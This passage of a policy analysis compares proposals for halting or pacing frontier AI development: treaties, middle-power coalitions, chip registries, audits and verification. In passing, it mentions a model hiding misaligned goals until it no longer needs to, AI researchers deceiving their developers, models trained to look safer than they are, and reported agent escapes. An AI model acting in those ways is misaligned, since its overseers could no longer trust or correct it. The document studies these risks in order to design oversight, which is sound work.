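The proposal is ambiguous about the burden of proof. It says that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be, the first wording would stop the model and the second would let it continue. A drafter has to choose between them, and only the first would make the treaty a reliable way to halt development.

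The trigger could also come too late. Suppose an institute tests a model every three months, and the model becomes dangerous just after a test. If the institute takes a month to reach its next verdict and the government takes another month to act, the developer will have had a dangerous model for five months. By then, its staff could have used the model for research, or a thief could have copied it. These figures are illustrative, but any system that tests models after training has a gap like this.

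Tests may miss a model's dangers. Scholefield and colleagues call evaluation an immature science in which rewording a prompt can change the result, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The British safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Kokotajlo adds that a capable model with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. MIRI's compute limit does not rely on tests because it applies before the dangerous model exists, but it also stops many models that would have been harmless.

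The trigger also stops only a single model rather than the whole field. If an American institute halted the leading American model, Chinese companies could continue until a Chinese institute objected to theirs. The country with the stricter institute would fall behind, which a treaty-first plan is supposed to prevent. Members could agree instead that a finding against one model stops work on all models of similar capability in every member state. That would give each government a way to stop the other's companies, so they would also need a fast joint review of the evidence.

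A government that doubts the danger can still sign the treaty much more easily than MIRI's, because it may expect never to have to stop anyone. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to concrete harm, and they want companies to report incidents to build up evidence. This approach could work well if the danger comes with clear warnings.

| Plan | What comes first | When developers must stop | Who decides |
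|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Declarations, shared information and trials of verification | When the full treaty takes effect | US and Chinese governments |
| AI 2040: Plan A | A joint decision to pause | At once, before the main negotiations | US and Chinese governments |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A signed treaty, audits and model tests | When a model poses an unacceptable risk | Safety institutes, with governments to enforce |

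### The bargaining objection

With good verification, each government can tell whether the other is keeping a deal, but the two still have to agree on its terms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal because the scenario explains in detail how governments would see all compute use and how each could destroy the other's compute, but lacks procedures for making decisions.

The hardest term to settle is which country stays ahead, because the terms most likely to attract China are also the most likely to put off the United States. If a treaty froze both countries where they stood, China would be agreeing to remain behind, perhaps for decades. If it let China catch up, the United States would lose its lead, which MIRI lists among the drawbacks of its own proposed agreement.

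A simple calculation shows when both countries could accept a deal. Suppose American leaders think they have an 80% chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and Chinese leaders put their own chance at 40%. The figures add up to more than 100% because each side is optimistic. Let victory have a value of 1, and defeat or catastrophe a value of 0. If racing carries a risk c of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.8 × (1 − c) for the United States and 0.4 × (1 − c) for China. Suppose also that a perfectly verified deal would remove the risk and leave a total value of 1 to divide. Neither side will accept less than it expects to get from racing.

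| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Washington's minimum | Beijing's minimum | Can any division satisfy both? | Can an even division? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.38 | No | No |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |

With these invented numbers, some deal is possible once both sides put the risk of racing at about 17% or more, but Washington would accept an even division only if it put that risk at 37.5% or more. Between those two figures, the countries could agree on terms that kept the United States ahead, but not on the rough equality that Plan A aims for. A deal may also leave some danger, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. If a deal in the example carried that same 15% risk, Washington would have to put the risk of racing at about 47% before it accepted an even division.

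Anthropic supports talks with China on safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its advantage in compute with tighter export controls. The example partly supports this view. If the controls convinced both sides that the United States had a 90% chance of winning and China 10%, their estimates of their own chances would no longer add up to more than 100%, and even a small risk of catastrophe would leave room for a deal. But the United States would then demand nearly everything, and China might prefer to build its own chip industry and negotiate later.

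Kokotajlo mainly replies that Washington overrates what it would give up. He compares Plan A to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which the leading power also restrained itself to get a deal. He says nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, whereas he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers under current conditions. A president could also use superintelligence against political opponents at home, so other Americans have reason to want limits on it. If he is right, the true value of c in the example is high, and a victory would be worth less than 1 to most Americans. MIRI likewise argues that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act.

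This reply persuades only people who accept the estimate of risk, and those who now lead American policy do not appear to. Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo now favours starting with American rules.

He also answers the complaint about decision procedures. He expects the deal to look less like a single treaty and more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would stay in constant contact and settle the details as they went, even while the two countries spied on each other. This is a reasonable way to handle technical questions that nobody can foresee. It is less convincing as a way to divide power, because the wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking them, and they fell out soon after it surrendered. If the first dispute under Plan A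 was about how much compute each country could have, officials would need an agreed rule or an arbiter.

Other countries would want a say. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have something the United States and China need, as do the countries that would host the data centres. They could ask for security guarantees, access to technology or exemptions in return. The paper criticises the scenario's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". This bargaining need not delay a first pause, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. But the chip controls would need the suppliers' cooperation soon afterwards, so negotiators should find out what those countries want before drafting the terms.

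Some people would object to the monitoring itself. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the direct effect of Plan A's chip rules would probably be to raise prices by a few percent, while the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a month of ordinary progress would cancel a 3% increase. MIRI's plan would intrude more on people because it would also restrict research. Governments would have to interview AI researchers and gather intelligence on their work. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so few people would be under scrutiny, but they would have good reason to object.

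### How long it lasts and how it ends

MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades. It says five years might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short, and nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. Before the restrictions are lifted, it would like to see a research field with a record of solving such problems over many years, broad agreement that the methods work, and a development project that the whole world can monitor.

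Development resumes sooner under Plan A. After the first pause, companies train more capable models under supervision until the mid-2030s, when the countries pause again once AI outperforms top human experts. Those systems then help work out how to make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this alone in a decade, but he thinks a billion AI researchers, each working at a hundred times human speed, might do it in a few years if they were honest and shared their developers' goals. If they failed, Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

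The main disagreement is over whether anyone can safely use AI to solve alignment. MIRI calls this an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be too weak to help, stronger ones may already be dangerous, and it would be hard to know whether they were really cooperating. Kokotajlo's estimate holds only if the AIs doing the research are not deceiving anyone, and he thinks hidden failures are quite plausible. So Plan A needs a partial solution to alignment before AI can help with the rest. MIRI's plan doesn't, but it has to stay in force for much longer while human researchers work.

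A long halt also makes cheating more rewarding. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little, because the open projects would be far ahead. Under a complete halt, the same project could take the lead. MIRI accepts that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Supporters of a long halt answer that the extra decades are worth this risk. One person who worked on the scenario for months would rather try to gain more than 25 years, or restrict the supply of compute so heavily that progress took 15 to 30 years. The scenario includes an alternative with a longer stop, Plan S, which one co-author has said might be better than Plan A.

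The plans also differ on what happens if a country leaves. MIRI's draft would require the country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards, the remaining members could still act against it if it worked towards superintelligence. This might restrain a small state, but nobody could force the United States or China to dismantle its data centres without risking a war between nuclear powers. MIRI notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

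For countries that want stronger protection, MIRI suggests switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or placing data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Either option would make the exit terms in MIRI's proposal similar to Plan A's, and small violations would pose the same difficulty.

MIRI's consensus rule could also prolong the halt. The Executive Council can relax the main restrictions only if all its members agree, so either founder could keep the halt in place after the other had decided it was safe to resume. This guards against one government ending the halt too hastily. But if a government wanted to resume and could not persuade the other, its only lawful way out would be to withdraw and give up its chips, so it would be strongly tempted to resume in secret.

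## Starting with a coalition of willing states

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the leading models, so if other countries bind themselves first, limits on their own developers will stop very little frontier work. Those countries can affect the rest only through what they sell to the United States and China, buy from them or host for them.

Most plans of this kind rely on middle powers, a term that in writing on AI usually means advanced economies other than the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about which states the term covers.

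*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the companion to the middle-power proposal, explains why these countries might act. It predicts that a superpower race will end with one country dominating all the others, humans losing control of AI, or a war that the side losing the race starts before it is too late. A middle power could ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the patron would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. Even then, the ally would have no defence against anything the patron later chose to do.

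This reasoning assumes that AI will automate most AI research, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. According to the paper, the outcome is much harder to predict if progress levels off before then. A government that expects progress to level off has far less reason to join.

### Which countries would be enough

The table compares some possible groups with the middle-power agreement's thresholds of 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. It uses rounded 2024 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

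| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17% | 6% | No |
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 33% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |

Rich countries can easily meet the GDP condition, but to meet the population condition they need either India or several other very large countries, most of which have no frontier developers and little control over the supply of chips. India could demand major concessions in return for signing.

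Size is also a poor measure of influence over AI. The Netherlands has about 1% of the world's GDP and 0.2% of its people, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The agreement could take effect without the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and its members would then have little to threaten anyone with. A drafter could require some of these suppliers to join before the restrictions start, but any one of them could then hold up the agreement.

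### What members would do

Members would accept a system of checks on their own AI development, and the proposal suggests using the parts of MIRI's draft that limit training, track chips and restrict research. Members would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.

The agreement would set red lines for dangerous research and attach a penalty to each, so an outsider would know in advance what it risked. Because all members would impose the penalty together, any retaliation would fall on the whole group rather than on one country.

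To apply the penalties, the coalition would have to find out what American and Chinese companies were doing, but those companies would not admit its inspectors. Many of the likely members rely heavily on American intelligence, and Washington would be unlikely to help them build a case against American companies. Members could inspect one another well enough, but they would know least about the United States and China, the countries that matter most. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, wants middle powers to keep international cooperation alive, but warns in *The Future of Multilateralism* that arms agreements without tough inspection harm the states that honour them.

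The United States could also pressure members one at a time. It might offer one country an exemption from tariffs and threaten another's defence guarantee to make leaving early look attractive. Heavy penalties for leaving would help keep members in, but they would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

The proposal gives no date by which the superpowers would join. In the proposal, the trade measures become more costly for outsiders as membership grows, until either superpower could badly damage the other by joining and leaving it alone against the rest of the world. This pressure could work quickly once one of them joined, but until then each might prefer to wait. The proposal also acknowledges that if superpowers believed ASI was close, even complete economic isolation might not stop them. The coalition therefore has to form while its members still have little direct evidence of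 the danger.

### A treaty that two states could start

An earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), needed far fewer members. It would have entered into force 60 days after the second country ratified it, so any two states, however small, could have started it. Each later member would have been bound 30 days after ratifying.

The treaty would have required members to ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. Members would have reviewed the higher limit at annual conferences in Geneva as methods improved. They would also have committed to negotiating the creation of an international agency, which could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build and use superintelligence safely.

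The ban covered possession and use as well as development. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit, so the first two members would have had to give up the best chatbots while everyone else kept them. MIRI's later draft avoids this by letting people keep using existing models.

Miotti's draft also had no trade penalties for countries that stayed out. Members would have reported suspected work on dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. A member could leave with six months' notice. The low threshold would have let the treaty start quickly, but its first members would have given up a lot while putting almost no pressure on countries outside it.

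A 20% threshold, by contrast, may take years to reach. A drafter could combine the two thresholds by requiring members to declare their large chip clusters as soon as two states ratify, and delaying the costly trade measures until the coalition is large enough to use them.

### Parliaments first

Andrea Miotti now runs ControlAI. The group's current plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, calls for individual countries to pass national laws first and then build enough agreement and pressure for an international treaty. The laws it recommends largely match Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*.

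The plan does not depend on a particular country going first. Miotti expects support in one parliament to make the next slightly easier to persuade. ControlAI started with no supporters in Britain, and the ones it won there helped introduce it to lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the United States. By 2026 more than 130 lawmakers had publicly backed its campaigns. That is a good record for a small group, but signing a campaign statement is a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a licensing system.

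In December 2025, two witnesses with ties to ControlAI gave a Canadian House of Commons committee a more detailed order of steps (*Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, 2025). Connor Leahy, who advises the group, wanted Canada to prevent superintelligence on its own soil and begin negotiating a worldwide prohibition. Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the group, distinguished superintelligence from the things that lead to it. He said each country should ban superintelligence at home immediately because no country could control it. Data centres and hacking tools have valuable uses, so he thought states should restrict them only by agreement, and no country should have to give up those uses while others continue developing them.

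Alfour's division would make it easy for a country to go first, because the country would give up only something he thinks would harm it anyway. But a law against superintelligence is hard to enforce without limits on the systems that lead to it, and he would leave many of those limits to the treaty. ControlAI's plan is stricter and includes hacking among the capabilities a country could prohibit now. A government would need this stricter plan for its own ban to have much effect before a treaty.

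Advocates most often suggest Canada and Britain as leaders. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which several Canadian MPs and senators support, calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues for Britain, citing its early rules on in vitro fertilisation, the AI summits it began and its AI Security Institute. Unlike Canada, Britain has a leading AI company, Google DeepMind, headquartered in London. A British halt would directly stop work there, at least until the company's researchers moved.

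### A coalition around the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds the coalition around the country that leads the field. The plan has four parts:

1. Governments regulate large training runs at home. Companies at first only notify them of a run, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval before they start. Auditors check how companies use the largest data centres.

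2. An International AI Agency monitors these national systems and makes them more alike. It would grow out of the existing network of government safety institutes, and is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

3. A Secure Chips Agreement allows only countries that meet the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. It would begin with a registry of chips, followed by random audits and later by security features on the chips themselves.

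4. The United States and its allies take over frontier training in a joint public-private project. They start with a pilot, fold in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries last.

Countries would join because membership gave them chips. The middle-power coalition cannot offer this reward at first, since most of the best chips are American designs. Belfield also points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, so chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

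This plan would control the pace of development rather than halt it. The joint project would keep training frontier models, and could slow down only if the United States agreed. Belfield expects building the institutions to take years or decades. The plan also depends on American politics. It was meant to build partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

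The idea still has influential supporters. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that at the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against AI risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. At a meeting in Ottawa that week, one policy advocate said employees at several frontier companies did not consider the American government a reliable partner, so they wanted middle powers to act.

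### Chips and the machines that make them

The chip supply chain is middle powers' strongest lever. Besides ASML's machines, it depends on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost all leading AI processors, and on South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung. Together with the American company Micron, these two dominate the market for the fast memory those processors need. MIRI describes China's attempts to replace each of these steps as slow.

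How quickly the coalition's pressure takes effect depends on which part of the chip supply chain it cuts off. If TSMC stopped deliveries, American companies would notice within weeks. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip output might not be affected for a year or more, because factories need time to install new machines and can keep using the ones they have.

Neither measure would affect chips already in data centres. Suppose a country's stock doubles every year until deliveries stop completely. Two years later, it would have about as many chips as when deliveries stopped, a quarter of what it had expected. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the estimate that MIRI cites, the country's effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three-fifths of the earlier speed. The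 embargo would slow development considerably but not halt it, and the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within several years.

China already faces much of this embargo, because it cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines or Nvidia's best chips. The embargo would therefore mostly threaten the United States, the country suppliers are least free to use it against. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection. ASML makes its light sources in California, so Washington could retaliate by stopping ASML's production. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona. It is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off American customers unless its leaders had come to fear superintelligence more than a Chinese invasion.

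Using export controls as leverage could also damage other controls. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that unilateral and coercive export controls endanger the international arrangements that limit trade in weapons and related goods. A coalition with published rules would do less damage than one country acting alone, but its targets would still call the controls coercion.

### Markets, sites and diplomacy

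The European Union has the most to offer as a market. Its AI Act lets the European Commission have a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn from sale in Europe, and fine a company that refuses. But this power covers models on the European market, not training elsewhere, so a coalition would probably need new laws to ban the products of any company that crossed its red lines.

A ban would cut the company's revenue as soon as it took effect, but it would slow training only if neither investors nor the company's own government made up the loss. Europeans would lose tools that their competitors kept, and the United States would probably respond with tariffs. According to MIRI, import bans would also keep foreign companies with no safety costs from undercutting those inside the coalition.

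Countries with cheap energy or cold weather can gain leverage over AI development by hosting data centres. Chatham House, a London think tank, gives the Gulf states, Canada, Sweden and Finland as examples, and thinks energy could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030. A host government with the legal power could switch off a site in a day. In Britain, more than 10 MPs back an amendment that would give ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI. However, American companies have most of their compute in the United States, so they could move important training back there. A host that used the power even once would also find it harder to attract new data centres.

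So far, at least one important host has used its position to move closer to the United States, the leader in AI. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates joined Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced American technology. It now has a stake in the development that a coalition would ask it to stop.

Every member can use diplomacy, and it requires the least of them, but it cannot stop a training run. The Netherlands and South Korea have led worldwide talks on military AI, which produced declarations in favour of human control. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* calls such efforts mostly disjointed and reactive. Diplomats would do more to bring about a halt if they had an agreed text ready when one of the superpowers became interested.

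| Lever | Main holders | How soon it affects training | Main cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Weeks to months | Loss of sales and perhaps of American protection |
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands | A year or more | Loss of sales, and American retaliation against ASML |
| Market access | European Union, Japan | Revenue falls at once, training perhaps later | Worse AI tools and a trade war |
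| Data-centre sites | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries | Days, for work done there | Loss of investment |
| Diplomacy | Any member | Years | Very little |

Britain and France could also threaten force, since both have nuclear weapons. But a nuclear threat over a training run is all or nothing, and few people would believe it.

### Would it stop enough?

A policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting that BetaKit attended said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has made a similar argument against calls for a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the institute cited the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

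At the Canadian hearing, MP Gabriel Hardy asked whether other countries would take the lead if Canada slowed down. Alfour answered that stopping work on superintelligence would not hurt Canada, because any country that built it would endanger its own security. This is a reason for Canada not to build superintelligence, but it does not explain how Canada would stop anyone else.

MIRI deals more fully with countries that stay out. A coalition that controls chips, factories and cloud computing can deny computing power to outside projects. It can also ban its citizens from funding, teaching or working on prohibited research anywhere in the world, which would make it harder for researchers to move. But MIRI expects the United States and China to join early. They would pay for most of the monitoring at first, and members would gain access to the coalition's computing clusters. Middle powers acting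 alone would have to split the cost and would have much less computing power to offer.

The better reply is that middle powers only have to make a deal between Washington and Beijing more attractive than a race, not stop the training themselves. In the earlier bargaining example, with a 25% risk of catastrophe, Washington expected 0.60 from racing and would have refused an even split worth 0.50. If the coalition's penalties reduced the value of racing by 0.10 for any country that raced, Washington would have no reason to refuse. At a 5% risk, the penalties would have to reduce it by 0.26.

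These units are fractions of the value of winning. A president who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent world leadership might count even a deep recession as a loss of much less than a tenth of that value. The coalition could therefore change the decision of a government that was already worried, but it would probably have little effect on one that was confident of winning and unafraid of losing control. It is better used to support talks between the superpowers than to replace them.

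Middle powers might instead use the same influence to secure a share of the benefits of superintelligence. Forethought expects American companies to build it, and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and to use its need for their help to avoid being left behind. If the Netherlands promises its chipmaking machines in return for a share of the benefits, it cannot also withhold them to bring about a halt. Forethought's plan is safer for a country that trusts the United States to control superintelligence and to keep its promises afterwards, but the coalition makes more sense for a country that doubts either.

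### When a coalition stalls

The clearest warning sign would be a coalition that grew without gaining any important supplier. Thirty countries that make no chips, host few data centres and buy little AI would matter less than the Netherlands alone. Separate deals would be another bad sign, particularly if a supplier or host joined an American programme that promised it chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers could jointly buy some technology within Pax Silica, a US-led partnership. The more their industries depend on such arrangements, the harder it would be for them to join an embargo against the United States.

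If members gave speeches but passed no laws, that would also show that a coalition was stuck. At Davos in January 2026, Carney called on middle powers to work together, but an adviser at the Ottawa meeting complained of little meaningful follow-up. Before the agreement took effect, serious members would appoint inspectors, declare their own large chip clusters and give ministers the power to restrict exports. Members that kept approving new frontier data centres instead would probably not expect the agreement ever to take effect.

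Leicht suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that progress is slow because middle powers do not realise how far and how fast AI is advancing. Leicht does not support a halt, and counts attempts to hinder AI progress among the mistakes these countries might make as a result. But the same lack of awareness is a problem for a coalition, because governments that expect ordinary technological change will not risk a trade war to stop it. Budgets and defence plans that assume modest AI progress would be better evidence of this lack of awareness than communiqués.

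The first breach would show whether members were willing to enforce the agreement. If a company crossed a published red line and members spent months discussing whether to apply the agreed penalty, both superpowers would learn that they could ignore the other red lines.

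## Preparations that need neither a ban nor a treaty

A president who decided tomorrow to stop frontier training would have to ask the companies which runs were under way, and would have few ways to prove to the Chinese government that those runs had stopped. A government can fix much of this before deciding whether to halt.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the missing capability an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Both work at MIRI, which favours a long halt, but they argue that people who disagree should still want the switch, because a government that can monitor and restrict frontier AI can also deal better with terrorists who misuse it. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, such as what an emergency plan should include and which chips governments would have to monitor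 once a halt began. One risk of the switch is that a government could use it to stop training runs for political reasons.

Fist and colleagues wrote their 23 recommendations for more sceptical readers. The full version, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favours measures that cost little or bring other benefits even if AI never automates its own research. None of the 23 would limit American training runs. AI Futures Project goes further and wants the government and companies to try out its pacing rules now, above all a requirement to devote 5% to 20% of compute to published safety research. As a fallback, it proposes testing only the methods of checking, without enforcing a minimum, which sceptics could also accept.

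### Access to internal evaluations

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies, with the developer's agreement, vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

A month's access before release is too short for officials to catch a company using a new model for its own research. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, or a version of it, about six weeks before its release, so officials with 30 days' access would have first seen it about 12 days after the staff did. Even 90 days would not help with a model that the company never releases. The vetting rules are also confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the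 president to publish them. Until he does, outsiders cannot judge whether the arrangement is worth turning into law.

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. It has also recommended a staff of 184, some of whom would work inside AI companies. Two bills would add legal duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to send the department regular confidential reports on the risks of models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that greatly speed up AI research, even if no customer ever uses them. According to the institute, neither California's law nor New York's would have made OpenAI disclose that its agents had escaped in July.

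If regulators cannot see internal models, they cannot reliably tell when a rule tied to a certain level of capability should take effect. This would affect American pacing rules and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty more than MIRI's compute limit.

### Auditors who already know the company

AI Futures Project would have the government and companies decide in advance who the auditors are, what they may see and how AI can help them. None of this needs a new law as long as the companies cooperate, though a government agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. Because an AI auditor's memory is easy to wipe, unlike a human's, the AI could read trade secrets and report only whether the company had broken a rule. But both sides have to trust the AI, and Beijing probably would not accept an American model as an auditor, even if American officials might.

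Audits would be useful even before there was a rule to enforce, because regulators do not know how companies normally divide their compute. According to the Institute for Progress, leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers. If so, a rule requiring 70% of compute to serve customers would make them shift more than a fifth of their total. A few months of audits would show how disruptive that would be. AI Futures Project also wants companies to disclose whether they have trained models to look safer than they are, but doubts that any company will volunteer this while its competitors stay silent.

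Auditors who arrive on the day the halt begins will spend the first weeks learning how the company works, and a country that halts alone with a lead of four to eight months can't easily spare those weeks.

### Records of chips and their users

Chip records matter most to treaty-first plans, because American courts can question employees and seize accounts to enforce a national halt but cannot do this in China.

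The Institute for Progress wants the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to build a registry from chipmakers' customer records. It also supports the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where AI chips are. The registry should also record who rents the chips, because knowing their location is not enough. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through cloud services. An official who knew only that the chips were in Thailand would have seen nothing wrong.

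Even a good registry may miss many chips. Suppose manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 10 million H100s and officials could account for 99% of them. The missing 1% would be the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, easily enough to break MIRI's training limit. MIRI wants intelligence agencies to look for such chips with satellite and infrared images and by comparing production with known deliveries, much as they track nuclear material. This work should start early, because a sale takes minutes to record but may be impossible to reconstruct after the chips have changed hands three times.

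### The power to stop a training run

A president may lack clear authority to order a pause. Officials can draft the order in advance, along with a bill to support it.

Dario Amodei proposed part of the necessary authority in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic accompanied with a legislative proposal on model testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can with unsafe aircraft. Alex Amadori of ControlAI objected that governments must restrict development worldwide, rather than deployment. He is right that blocking a release does not stop a training run, but the agency would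 employ people who could judge whether a model is dangerous, and Congress could later extend its authority to training.

Companies save copies of a model throughout its training, so engineers can stop a run and later continue from the last copy with little loss. But somebody could also take a saved copy of the half-trained model and finish it elsewhere. A drafter should therefore specify who at each company must stop the run, how that person proves it has stopped, and where the saved copies go. The Institute for Progress suggests a highly secure government data centre that could hold the most sensitive models. It cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, of $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one. A drill would show how many hours after the president's order the last chip goes idle.

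### Verification between distrustful states

The Institute for Progress describes four ways to check how another country uses its chips. Devices in a data centre could record its power use, which gives clues about the kind of work it is doing. Secure mechanisms in the chips could help confirm what they had run. A computer could automatically rerun a small sample of the work and check whether the results matched. An AI that both sides trusted could read everything and report whether the owner had kept the agreement, before its memory is erased. None of these methods is mature, and even by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

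The institute wants CAISI and industry to set up a consortium that would pay for research, provide test clusters and eventually coordinate the construction of a data centre that outsiders can verify. A good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. The institute's best idea is a contest, since neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to trust a tool that only its designers have tried to break. Teams would receive small clusters, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated.

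AI Futures Project explains why a national halt needs less of this research. An American company would probably not tamper with the machines in its own data centres, so audits combined with software checks could provide enough security. A government could tamper with the hardware or interfere with its supply, so an international agreement needs physical devices, such as network traffic monitors.

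| Preparation | What goes wrong without it in a national halt | What goes wrong without it in a US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internal evaluations | Regulators tighten or relax the rules too late | Each government learns of a dangerous model after its developer has used it |
| Auditors | The halting country loses weeks of its lead | The two governments must choose auditors while development continues |
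| Chip records | Companies can move work to rented chips abroad | Either side can suspect a hidden project, and neither can disprove it |
| Power to stop a run | Companies challenge the order in court | A government signs but cannot make its companies comply |
| Verification tools | Little, if auditors and courts do their work | Each country may have to switch off most of its chips |

The institute recommends lengthening the American lead, another preparation that mainly helps a country halting alone. It estimates that lead at about eight months and thinks that tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, together with measures against distillation, might in the best case extend it to more than two years. It also expects a longer lead to strengthen American negotiators, though Beijing might take the new controls as a reason not to negotiate.

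### Companies as first movers

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not yet ask the government to slow anything down. The letter eventually gained more than 1,300 signatories, and the Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it and that it did not define the mechanisms. The vagueness probably helped it win support, because people who want a treaty with China and people who want only more research on verification could both sign it. About three-quarters of the signatories on the public list in late July worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, so the letter is weaker evidence of what the rest of the industry wants.

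In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps in September: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. A company can take the first step alone, but the other two require cooperation from competitors and foreign governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

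Later that month the White House produced an accord of its own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* set out its four layers:

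1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure the company acts on them.

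Business Standard points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, though they will meet regularly to work on standards. None of the four layers limits training or research, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still develop AI faster than before.

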